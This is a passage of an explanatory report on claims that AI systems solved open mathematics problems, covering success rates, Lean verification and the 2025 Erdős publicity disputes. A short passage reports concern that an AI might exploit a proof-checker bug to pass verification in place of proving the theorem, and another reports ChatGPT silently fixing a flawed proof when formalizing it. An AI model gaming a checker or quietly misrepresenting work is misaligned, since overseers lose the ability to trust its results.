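- 13 of the 700 problems received such an answer, or 1.9%.
- 4 of the 700 received a new result, or 0.6%.
- 2 of the 700 received a complete new solution, or 0.3%.

The 0.6% figure is the most relevant one for someone who wants to know how such a system does on an open problem. The ratio of 53 candidate answers to each new result may matter more to someone who has to employ people to read the answers.

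The team's experts thought that none of the four results would make a research paper on its own, and concluded that many open Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Announcing only #1051 would have given a very different impression of the same run.

### Nine of 353

In May 2026 DeepMind also reported both how many problems it tried and how many it resolved with AlphaProof Nexus, a system that writes its proofs in Lean. The system attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems in an open-source collection of formalized conjectures and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Lean checked the proofs, so nobody had to read through hundreds of wrong ones.

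Adamczewski and Bloom, however, trace the nine statements to seven problems, since the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants of others. They regard four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the system settled two of three parts, and for another it settled only a variant. For the last, the answer depends on which meaning of "density" Erdős had in mind. The people who formalized the problems, mostly for their own reasons, in effect chose which ones were in the set.

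DeepMind ran the same system on 492 conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences and reported 44 successes, or 9%, though *OEIS Open* notes that its repository contains only 38 of the proofs. Outsiders could compare other systems with DeepMind's because they could get the full list of conjectures, not just the successes. At a similar cost, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the 492 and GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, without a system built specially for proving theorems.

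### OpenAI's 372 of 4,000

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It said it had given its internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The number of families is about 9.3% of the number of problems.

This is a big improvement on the August announcement, which gave no denominator. But the numerator, 372, includes results that are not full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 and a special case for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions lowers the rate to about 5.9%.

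The successes weren't confined to neglected problems. By Leech and colleagues' count, they include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. One manuscript proves that a whole strip of the complex plane contains no zeros of the zeta function, which nobody had managed before. (The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since gone further.)

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of the kind of computing ChatGPT Pro subscribers get, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. It also said that the zeta-function result did not come from its standard procedure, so at least one of the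 372 got special treatment.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Within days, the company revised fourteen more. OpenAI said it had formalized the main results of 300 of the remaining 719, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

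The 722 manuscripts had drawn only 17 corrections, but people had had just days to read them. Liu reports that a proof-checking program he helped develop found mistakes in all 11 preprints it examined. A mistake doesn't necessarily invalidate a proof, and Liu chose examples that show the program at its best. Still, his result makes it likely that many errors remain among the manuscripts without a Lean proof. Even if half of the 372 eventually failed, the model would have obtained new results on more than 4% of the problems, a remarkable rate for open problems in mathematics.

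The figures 0.6%, 2.5% and 9.3% can't be read as a trend because they count different things. The first counts problems on one website, most of which turned out to need little more than attention. The second counts formal statements, several of which can belong to one problem. The third counts families of results, including partial results, on problems from across mathematics. AI certainly improved a lot over those ten months, but measuring that improvement would require running the old and new systems on the same list.

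### First Proof

The other approach is to have someone else choose the problems before the AI starts. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their current research under the name First Proof. They had short proofs of all ten but had never put them online, so every problem was solvable and no model could have copied the answer. Entrants had a week to work on the problems (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

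This meant that entrants could not choose the problems. But in the first round they still ran their own systems, so what people did during the week depended on the entrant.

OpenAI initially claimed to have solved six of the ten problems, according to Anthropic (2026). After hearing from experts, OpenAI said that at least five solutions were likely correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong. The company described its human supervision as limited, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy, and that they passed on feedback from experts. For some problems, they submitted the best of a few attempts. The process also included exchanges between the internal model and ChatGPT to check and tidy the proofs.

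An expert's comment on a draft can easily contain mathematics that a non-expert could not have supplied, so the score of five out of ten is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone than it appears. It would help to know which of the five needed the feedback. A fixed list of problems also doesn't prevent selection, because people can still choose among attempts at each problem, as they did here.

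DeepMind entered Aletheia, and Liu records that a majority of assessors accepted six of its answers. The title of DeepMind's paper describes the entry as autonomous. If that is accurate, people gave Aletheia the problems and judged the results but contributed no ideas to the solutions, so its six answers are more informative about the AI than OpenAI's five. The difference of one problem means little, because different people judged the two entries and some assessors may have rejected answers that the majority accepted.

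In the second round, the organizers ran the four systems themselves, and thirty referees reviewed 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. This is usually much better than letting a company report its own score. The score of seven out of ten counts every problem that at least one system passed. By the formula, four systems that each had an independent 26% chance on every problem would also be expected to pass seven out of ten between them. Real systems tend to succeed on the same problems, so the individual scores were probably higher than 26%, but the best single system may well have passed fewer than seven.

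### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticized using his own website to measure AI progress, because its problems vary so much in difficulty. For FrontierMath Erdős, he went through the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The result was 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

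Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human guidance inside a published scaffold, with no internet access but with an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It succeeds if it proves the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the scores as of 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the two solutions cost $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. At $300 each, 68 attempts come to about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 for each of Astra's two solutions with the failures included.

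The researchers then kept using Astra outside the test's rules, with bigger budgets and different set-ups. After spending more than $220,000 in all, they had solutions to five of the 68 problems. One of the three additional solutions was to problem #1, which Erdős posed in 1931.

The score under the rules was two out of 68, but a company in the same position could truthfully have announced that its model had solved five major Erdős problems, including perhaps the oldest, for a few hundred dollars each. At least one successful attempt at each of the five cost between $47 and $617.

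The researchers decided not to count #1, which Astra solved during the official run for $405. Their software had charged Astra at about half its real price, so the model could spend more than $540 on each attempt. Excluding #1 seems right, but the software also showed the model the wrong balance while it worked, and the model might have paced its spending differently with the right one. The paper explains the decision, so readers can weigh it.

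### What a fixed test leaves to people

Somebody still has to choose the problems, and the choice affects the score. Bloom calls his selection very personal. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one good idea about them could settle several conjectures. Another three come from a single question, whether 5, 6 or 7 is the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. Proving any one answer would disprove the other two and could add three to the score.

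People also decide how the problems are worded. Volunteers had already formalized 50 of the conjectures in Lean. Software formalized the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Where a problem allowed several readings, he chose the one closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest. The models therefore could not answer an easier question instead, as Aletheia had often done.

Requiring a Lean proof probably makes the scores understate mathematical ability. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model might find a proof like that but exhaust its budget before formalizing it.

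People also decide how many attempts a model gets. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related test that runs each model four times on every problem. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem in each run would solve it at least once in four runs 34% of the time, so scores from that test aren't comparable with scores from a single attempt. A mathematician also has to confirm each solution before it counts in the headline figure.

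The AI doesn't have to find a problem worth solving in any of these tests. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. The mathematicians in First Proof had done that work before the test began, and Erdős had done most of it for the problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

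## Who checked that the proof is right and proves what the headline says

Fixed problem lists and published denominators only help if the answers counted as correct are correct. For a proof, this means checking whether each step follows from the ones before it, whether the theorem proved is the one in the headline, and whether anybody understands why it is true.

Lean automates the first check for any proof written in it. It helps with the second because a program can confirm that two formal statements are identical. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Lean does not help with the third check.

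### Nine readers of the unit distance disproof

Erdős's unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit for one very small ε.

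The May 2026 announcement came with a companion paper by nine mathematicians. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof that they had verified themselves. The construction uses number systems that extend the whole numbers and contain many elements of absolute value 1. Two points of such a system that differ by one of these elements are one unit apart when drawn in the plane. The square grid comes from the simplest of these systems, and the AI's new step was to use larger and larger ones.

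The nine improved the proof while checking it. The model's version balanced several prime numbers against each other, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw after reading it that a single prime was enough. The group could also calculate an explicit exponent, about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸.

These readers did all three checks together. They followed the steps, the statement was short and familiar, and they could explain the idea to others. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. This is good evidence that they had understood the first proof.

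Expert readers can still miss things, but Lean versions of the proof followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one that is 14,831 lines long, while the full version has 1.2 million. It is shorter because it assumes two known theorems instead of proving them. Its developers compared their statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand, so a little human reading replaced most of the code in the longer version.

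A second AI's approval of a proof written in ordinary language is much weaker evidence. Bloom complains of papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human will ever read, with the proof, the check and the text all written by AI. Liu reports that three leading models reviewed a paper on the Manin constant for 12 rounds without finding an error, and then Liu's own checking program found one.

### The Riemann proof and its 17 million lines

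Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines of code and no comments.

Nobody read all of that. Even so, within about a day the communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. The joint statement follows four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog: is the formal statement right, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid? Buzzard had published the post eight days before Alpöge's release, so nobody chose the criteria to suit this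 proof.

The statement was the part that people inspected by hand. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the two lines of Lean that define the statement in Mathlib. They mean that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeros at the negative even numbers are well understood, and the hypothesis does not concern them. The function has no true value at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there anyway, so the statement excludes that point too.

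Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition, and volunteers read it again, along with the definitions it depends on. The definition also predated the proof by more than a year, since Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

The volunteers also had to rule out the possibility that the code, somewhere in its 17 million lines, redefined a term so that the final theorem only looked like the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote a short file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

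Computers did the rest of the checking. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped to check its own proof, but anyone whose computer has about 100 GB of memory can repeat them. A few of the slowest runs were still going when the joint statement appeared, and Maier reports that no check had rejected the proof.

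Volunteers used several checkers because Lean's kernel is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. But he wrote a checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false statement, and con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof.

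After one day, the evidence that the Riemann proof was right was stronger than the evidence the unit distance disproof had from its nine readers. It was also unusually easy to check that the Riemann proof proves what the headline says, because the statement takes only a few lines and uses definitions that experts already trusted.

### When the Lean code proves something else

Many theorems are much harder to state. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Xena, the statement alone needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, since a garbled version would probably be false.

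Buzzard counted 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. That leaves about 250 results where Lean supports the main theorem, fewer than the 300 OpenAI reported, though the two counts may use different units.

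The written proof can be wrong even when Lean has verified the main theorem. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT quietly corrected the error and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

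Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. Another estimate has a different form and proof in Lean. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the paper still needs a referee, which seems right.

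They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, a classic problem that no computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so it gives little reason to doubt an expert who has compared one short statement with its Lean version.

### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Harmonic's Aristotle the formal statement of Erdős Problem 124, and within hours it produced a Lean proof. Vlad Tenev, Harmonic's co-founder and executive chairman, announced that the system had solved a problem open for nearly 30 years. The proof was correct, but the problem had two versions, and Aristotle had proved the easier one.

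The problem starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, the proof takes a few lines:

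1. List all the powers in increasing order, starting with one copy of 1 for each base.
2. Take any number x on the list. For each base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Because of the condition on the bases, all the powers below x together add up to at least x − 1.
4. So no number on the list exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is then a sum of numbers on the list.

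If 1 does not count, step 2 gives a smaller total for every base and the argument fails. The bases must also have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Erdős and three co-authors posed this harder version in 1996. Erdős omitted the common-factor condition when he stated the problem in two later papers, and the formal version followed their wording.

The statement matched something Erdős had published, so neither Lean nor the person who formalized the problem had made an obvious mistake. Most of Aletheia's correct but empty answers arose in a similar way. A reader who reads a claim that AI has solved a problem with a famous name should find the original paper and compare its conditions with those in the theorem. They should look especially closely if the proof is very short and the conjecture is decades old.

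### Forced and unforced Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's September proof concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it. Whether this solves the Millennium Prize Problem depends on the Clay Institute's official text, which Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote. It asks for a proof of any one of the four versions. In A and B, flows stay smooth and the force is zero. In C and D, a flow blows up under a smooth force. (In C, the force must also fade quickly at large distances and late times.)

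OpenAI's proof of C and D therefore satisfies the text. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved."

Many experts nevertheless had the unforced problem in mind, and Liu writes that OpenAI's result does not solve the unforced Millennium Problem. This disagreement is possible because versions A and C could both be true, if fluids blew up only when a force pushed them in the right way. A forced blowup therefore doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without a force. An unforced blowup would disprove A and also prove C, since zero counts as a smooth force.

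The unforced problem is also closer to what people want to know about fluids. Fefferman says mathematicians prefer a blowup without walls around the fluid because a wall might be causing it, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning applies to an external force, which might also be causing the blowup.

There is a mathematical reason too. With a force, one can choose the flow first and work out the force afterwards. If u is the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity, the required force is

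f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

Any flow that preserves volume satisfies the equations with this force f, even one designed to blow up. The hard part is keeping f smooth at the moment of blowup. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa built their flows from infinitely many layers, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. Making it smooth was a major achievement, but it is a different task from showing that a fluid can blow up without an external force.

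Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the unforced blowup on 20 November, with heavy use of AI. The proof follows one of the routes experts had expected, according to Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Buckmaster and Alpöge's general strategy is clear, but Tao thinks their paper needs more work to become a properly written proof.

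The proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote later that month, its numerical part was still unreleased and nobody independent had checked it. Volunteers had checked the much longer Riemann proof within a day, as people tend to put their effort into checking the most famous result.

The headline "AI solved a Millennium Problem" was therefore accurate in September, but "AI showed that fluids can blow up on their own" became accurate only in November. Two mathematicians worked on the November proof with the AI.

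### Proofs that nobody can explain

Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians said they had learned little from its Navier–Stokes solution. The Riemann proof is even harder to learn from. Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of it. He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary language that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it.

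The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this changes what a proof is. They point out that for most of history, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could understand those ideas, check them and build on them, so a proof gave each expert a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anybody's word. A formal proof can be valid without being intelligible. Their argument implies that mathematicians now have excellent testimony, from programs and the people who ran them, that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not the kind of reason that a proof used to provide.

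On this view, the November result lacks much of what makes proving a theorem an achievement. The argument does not apply to every AI proof. Nine people understood the unit distance disproof well enough to simplify it, so it easily passes the argument's test.

The obvious reply is that people now know the Riemann hypothesis is true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and that the proof confirms them all. Nobody has to understand the proof to use it this way. For example, volunteers combined Alpöge's code with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis.

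Some mathematicians also value certainty for its own sake. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the consistency and reliability of mathematics are what matter to him. His proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, depended on so much computation that he later led a project to formalize it.

A similar dispute arose in 1976, when Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map. Critics asked whether a proof that nobody could read through and check was really a proof. But people had devised the strategy of that proof and could explain why checking the cases was enough. For the Riemann hypothesis, even the strategy is unclear to almost everyone.

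"Empty" still seems too strong. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a set of professional guidelines from June 2026, lists certainty and understanding among the things proofs provide. The Riemann proof has already provided certainty, and understanding may follow. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and plans a proper write-up, and Tao points out that mathematicians at least have a human author to ask.

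An AI that finds a proof nobody understands has still found a proof, so the lack of understanding is no reason to lower one's estimate of how well AI can prove theorems. It does count against a broader milestone claim that AI can do a mathematician's job, which includes explaining results to other people.

### When checking counts against autonomy

Checking a finished result does not make it less autonomous. Claude's zeta-function argument was complete before Anthropic's mathematicians examined it, and journals don't list referees as co-authors. Alon and colleagues say that OpenAI's model generated the mathematics of the unit distance disproof in one shot, and that people then used Codex to improve the presentation. If they changed only the presentation, their editing did not make the result less autonomous either.

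It is different when people feed what they find back into the run. The model then has information that it did not produce, and the amount matters:

- "This is wrong, try again" usually gives away very little about a proof. It can give away a lot when the answer is a number. If there are ten plausible answers, a person who keeps rejecting the wrong ones will lead even a guesser to the right one.
- "Step 4 does not follow" is more useful, because it saves the model from searching for the mistake. Lean gives this kind of feedback automatically when a proof fails, so a person who does the same has mostly saved some computing.
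- "Step 4 fails, but it would work if you first proved this lemma" may supply the missing idea. This should count heavily against a claim of autonomy, unless the system could have found the lemma itself.

Software can give even the third kind of feedback. For example, the checking agent in Rethlas lists errors and gaps, with hints for repairing them. When a model writes these hints, they are part of the system's performance.

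Correcting a problem's statement also counts as human work. The forum members who clarified Problem #728 for Barreto helped pose the question. Nobody clarified Problem 124 before Aristotle finished. Aristotle's proof was fully autonomous, but the theorem was much easier than the announcement suggested.

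## Whether the result was new: the disputed claims of 2025

A proof can be correct and match its announcement exactly, but already have been in print for decades. This was the problem with the best-known mistaken claim of 2025.

### Ten "open" problems in October 2025

The events behind the dispute began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, tried using ChatGPT to check the literature. He gave it a screenshot of Erdős Problem 339 from Thomas Bloom's website, which listed the problem as open, and it answered with a reference to a paper containing the solution. According to Scientific American, Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work for OpenAI, and the two looked for lost solutions to other problems.

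What followed took place mostly on X. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) and Marcus's *Erdosgate* give most of the sequence:

- **11 or 12 October:** Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that GPT-5 Pro is "superhuman at literature search" and has just "solved" Problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". (eWeek gives the later date and Bubeck the earlier one.)
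- **The next few days:** Sellke reports that GPT-5 has identified solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open", with significant partial progress on eleven others.
- **Friday 17 October:** Bubeck spreads the news, saying that GPT-5 "found" solutions, and about 100,000 people see his post. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, writes that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which had "all been open for decades". Bloom replies that this is "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls the episode "embarrassing".
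- **18 October:** Bubeck deletes his post and says that people misunderstood him. Weil deletes his post too.
- **The following week:** Bubeck publishes a long explanation. He says he was excited about searching existing knowledge, not about AI discovering new results on its own.

Each restatement dropped a qualification. Bubeck said in his first post that somebody had solved the problem 20 years earlier. Sellke left this out, though "listed as open" was still accurate for a reader who knew what the list meant. "Found" can mean either that GPT-5 located an existing solution or that it worked one out. Weil then replaced "listed as open", which described a website's listing, with "previously unsolved", which was false.

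Marcus doesn't know anybody who believes Bubeck's explanation. The first post supports Bubeck, since nobody could read it as claiming a new proof. Bubeck's 17 October post is harder to defend, because he knew where the solutions came from and, as The Decoder points out, still chose the ambiguous wording.

Some of the criticism was inaccurate as well. The Decoder quoted Bloom as saying "misinterpretation", a milder charge than the one he made. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. But GPT-5 had supplied references to the papers, and it was people at OpenAI who described the results badly.

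The mistake was easy to make because a problem listed as "open" on Bloom's site may already have been solved. Bloom warns in a disclaimer that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that he may not know of every relevant paper. Professional mathematicians had also taken solved problems for open ones. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students, then found that it had been solved in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Bloom explained on the Lean community's chat server that by February 2026 the site took each problem's status from a community wiki so that other people could update it.

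### What GPT-5 did find

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), on 20 November. The ten problems appear in its chapter on literature search, in a section by Sawhney and Sellke. The two had asked GPT-5 about every problem listed as open, of which there were 685 at the end of October. Each prompt gave a link or screenshot and told GPT-5 to look for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. Software sent many of the queries in parallel, and GPT-5 helped filter the answers.

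The search found published solutions to ten problems, although the solution for Problem 883 covered only the second of two parts. It also found noteworthy partial progress on ten others and a misprint in the statement of one more. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

Several of the papers would have been very hard to find with an ordinary search engine. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed Problem 339 in a 100-page paper with many other problems and about 700 citations. The solution to Problem 515 was in a paper that proves a more general result in different vocabulary and doesn't mention Erdős or his question. The answer to Problem 1043 was a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated.

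In one case, GPT-5 also had to supply a small, easy argument that a search engine would not have made. Part of Problem 750 asks for a certain kind of infinite network in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. The paper GPT-5 found proves a different fact about such networks, that among any m points, one can keep at least (1 − ε)m and split them into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group has at least (1 − ε)m/2 points, which answers the question.

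Marcus says, admitting that he oversimplifies slightly, that GPT-5 crawled the web for solutions to problems people had already solved. This understates how much reading was involved, but it is much closer to the truth than Weil's version. The method was also useful. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly through literature searches.

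### The convex optimization claim of August 2025

Bubeck had also been at the center of an earlier claim, about gradient descent, a basic method for finding the minimum of a function. The method repeatedly takes a step downhill:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ)

Here ∇f(xₙ) is the slope at the current point and η controls the size of the step. The question in a recent paper had been when the improvement in the function's value is guaranteed never to grow from one step to the next. If the values are 10, 6, 4 and 3, the improvements are 4, 2 and 1, so the curve through the values is convex. With values of 10, 9 and 5, the improvement grows from 1 to 4, so the curve isn't convex.

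The answer depends on L, a limit on how quickly the slope can change. On 20 August Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of the paper and asked it to improve the main theorem without adding assumptions. The model took about 17 minutes.

| Source | Step sizes for which the curve is always convex |
|---|---|
| First version of the human paper | η up to 1/L |
| GPT-5 Pro | η up to 1.5/L |
| Second version of the human paper, already posted | η up to 1.75/L, which is the best possible |

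GPT-5 Pro's proof shows that each improvement exceeds the next by at least (1.5/L − η) times a squared quantity. That lower bound can't be negative when η is at most 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct.

The model had therefore improved the theorem it was given, but people had already published a better one. By November, Bubeck and his co-authors had placed the experiment in a chapter titled "Independent rediscovery of known results at the scientific frontier". The word "rediscovery" slightly overstates the result, because GPT-5 Pro didn't reach 1.75/L.

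"Independent" is well supported, however. The paper was too recent to be in GPT-5's training data, Bubeck found no web search in the model's reasoning, and the model's proof is quite different from the one in the paper's second version. He also says this was the only paper he tried, so there are no unreported failures. He estimates that some experts could have found the improvement in hours and most in a few days. He adds that OpenAI's internal models later derived 1.75/L from the question alone, but he doesn't mention checking whether those models had seen the second version.

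An independent rediscovery is nearly as good evidence of a model's ability as a new discovery, because the model had to do the same work. But it is not evidence that AI has added something to mathematics. Many of the arguments about novelty in 2025 came from confusing what a model can do with what AI has added to mathematics.

### Problem 333 at Christmas

Early on Christmas morning, two months after the October episode, Kevin Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 that he and Liam Price believed was a first. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no language model had autonomously resolved an Erdős problem before humans did. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977.

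The problem concerns a set A of whole numbers that becomes vanishingly rare among large numbers. Is there always a set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every number in A is a sum of two numbers in B? According to the site's entry for *Problem #333*, Erdős and Newman proved that such a B exists when A is the set of squares. But another theorem in the same paper implies that the answer in general is no, which Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked when they posed the question.

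DeepMind's Aletheia had already found the 1977 solution in its early December run, but the team was still checking the results and hadn't published them. Barreto admitted the mistake at once. He said it was the second time this had happened to him, called it "quite gut-wrenching", and asked the site's members to put more effort into searching the literature.

### Problem 397 and the olympiad test

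In January 2026, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 397. Aristotle translated the proof into Lean, and Terence Tao accepted it. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* called it a milestone.

The problem is about the central binomial coefficients, Cₘ = (2m choose m), which begin 2, 6, 20, 70. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these numbers equal without using any of them twice. There are infinitely many. For every whole number k from 3 upwards,

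Cₖ × C₂ₖ₋₂ × C₈ₖ²₋₈ₖ₊₂ = Cₖ₋₁ × C₂ₖ × C₈ₖ²₋₈ₖ₊₁

When k is 3, this becomes C₃ × C₄ × C₅₀ = C₂ × C₆ × C₄₉. The ratio between neighboring coefficients, Cₓ/Cₓ₋₁ = 2(2x − 1)/x, is enough to check it. C₅₀ is 3.96 times C₄₉, so dividing both sides by C₄₉ leaves 20 × 70 × 3.96 on the left and 6 × 924 on the right, which both equal 5,544.

Aletheia had found the same identity in December. Then somebody noticed that the problem was essentially the same as one on China's 2012 olympiad team selection test. On a forum page about that test, one poster had complained that the question was "too easy". The proof was correct, as Tao had said and the Lean check had confirmed, but the problem had stayed "open" only because nobody had connected it with an exam question that students had already answered.

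### Problem 728 and the suspected hint

No similar embarrassment followed for Problem 728, where the main doubt was whether a human had helped. After Barreto obtained the second proof on 6 January, some people believed it relied on a human's mathematical observation. Sothanaphan records that Barreto said he had provided none, and that Tao vouched for the result's autonomy, which helped settle the question.

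Tao's description was slightly more cautious. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro cracks an Erdos problem on its own* quotes him saying that AI solved it "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. People on the forum had told Barreto which version of the question to aim for, but by his account they hadn't told the model how to prove it.

No one had published the theorem before, so it appears to be new, but the method was fairly close to existing work. Carl Pomerance, the leading expert on the method, had shown that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides (2n choose n) for almost every n. Problem 728 needed a related result in which k grows with n. When forum participants asked Pomerance about it, he replied on 11 January that he could probably get something similar by adapting his old argument and adding a lemma. That lemma turned out to be identical to one in the AI's proof. He was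 able to reach the result within days of being asked, and he wrote up a slightly stronger version.

AI also solved Problems 729 and 401 that week, and people soon noticed that modified versions of the proof of 728 would settle both. The three solutions depend largely on one idea, though someone counting milestones would count three.

### Why old solutions keep turning up

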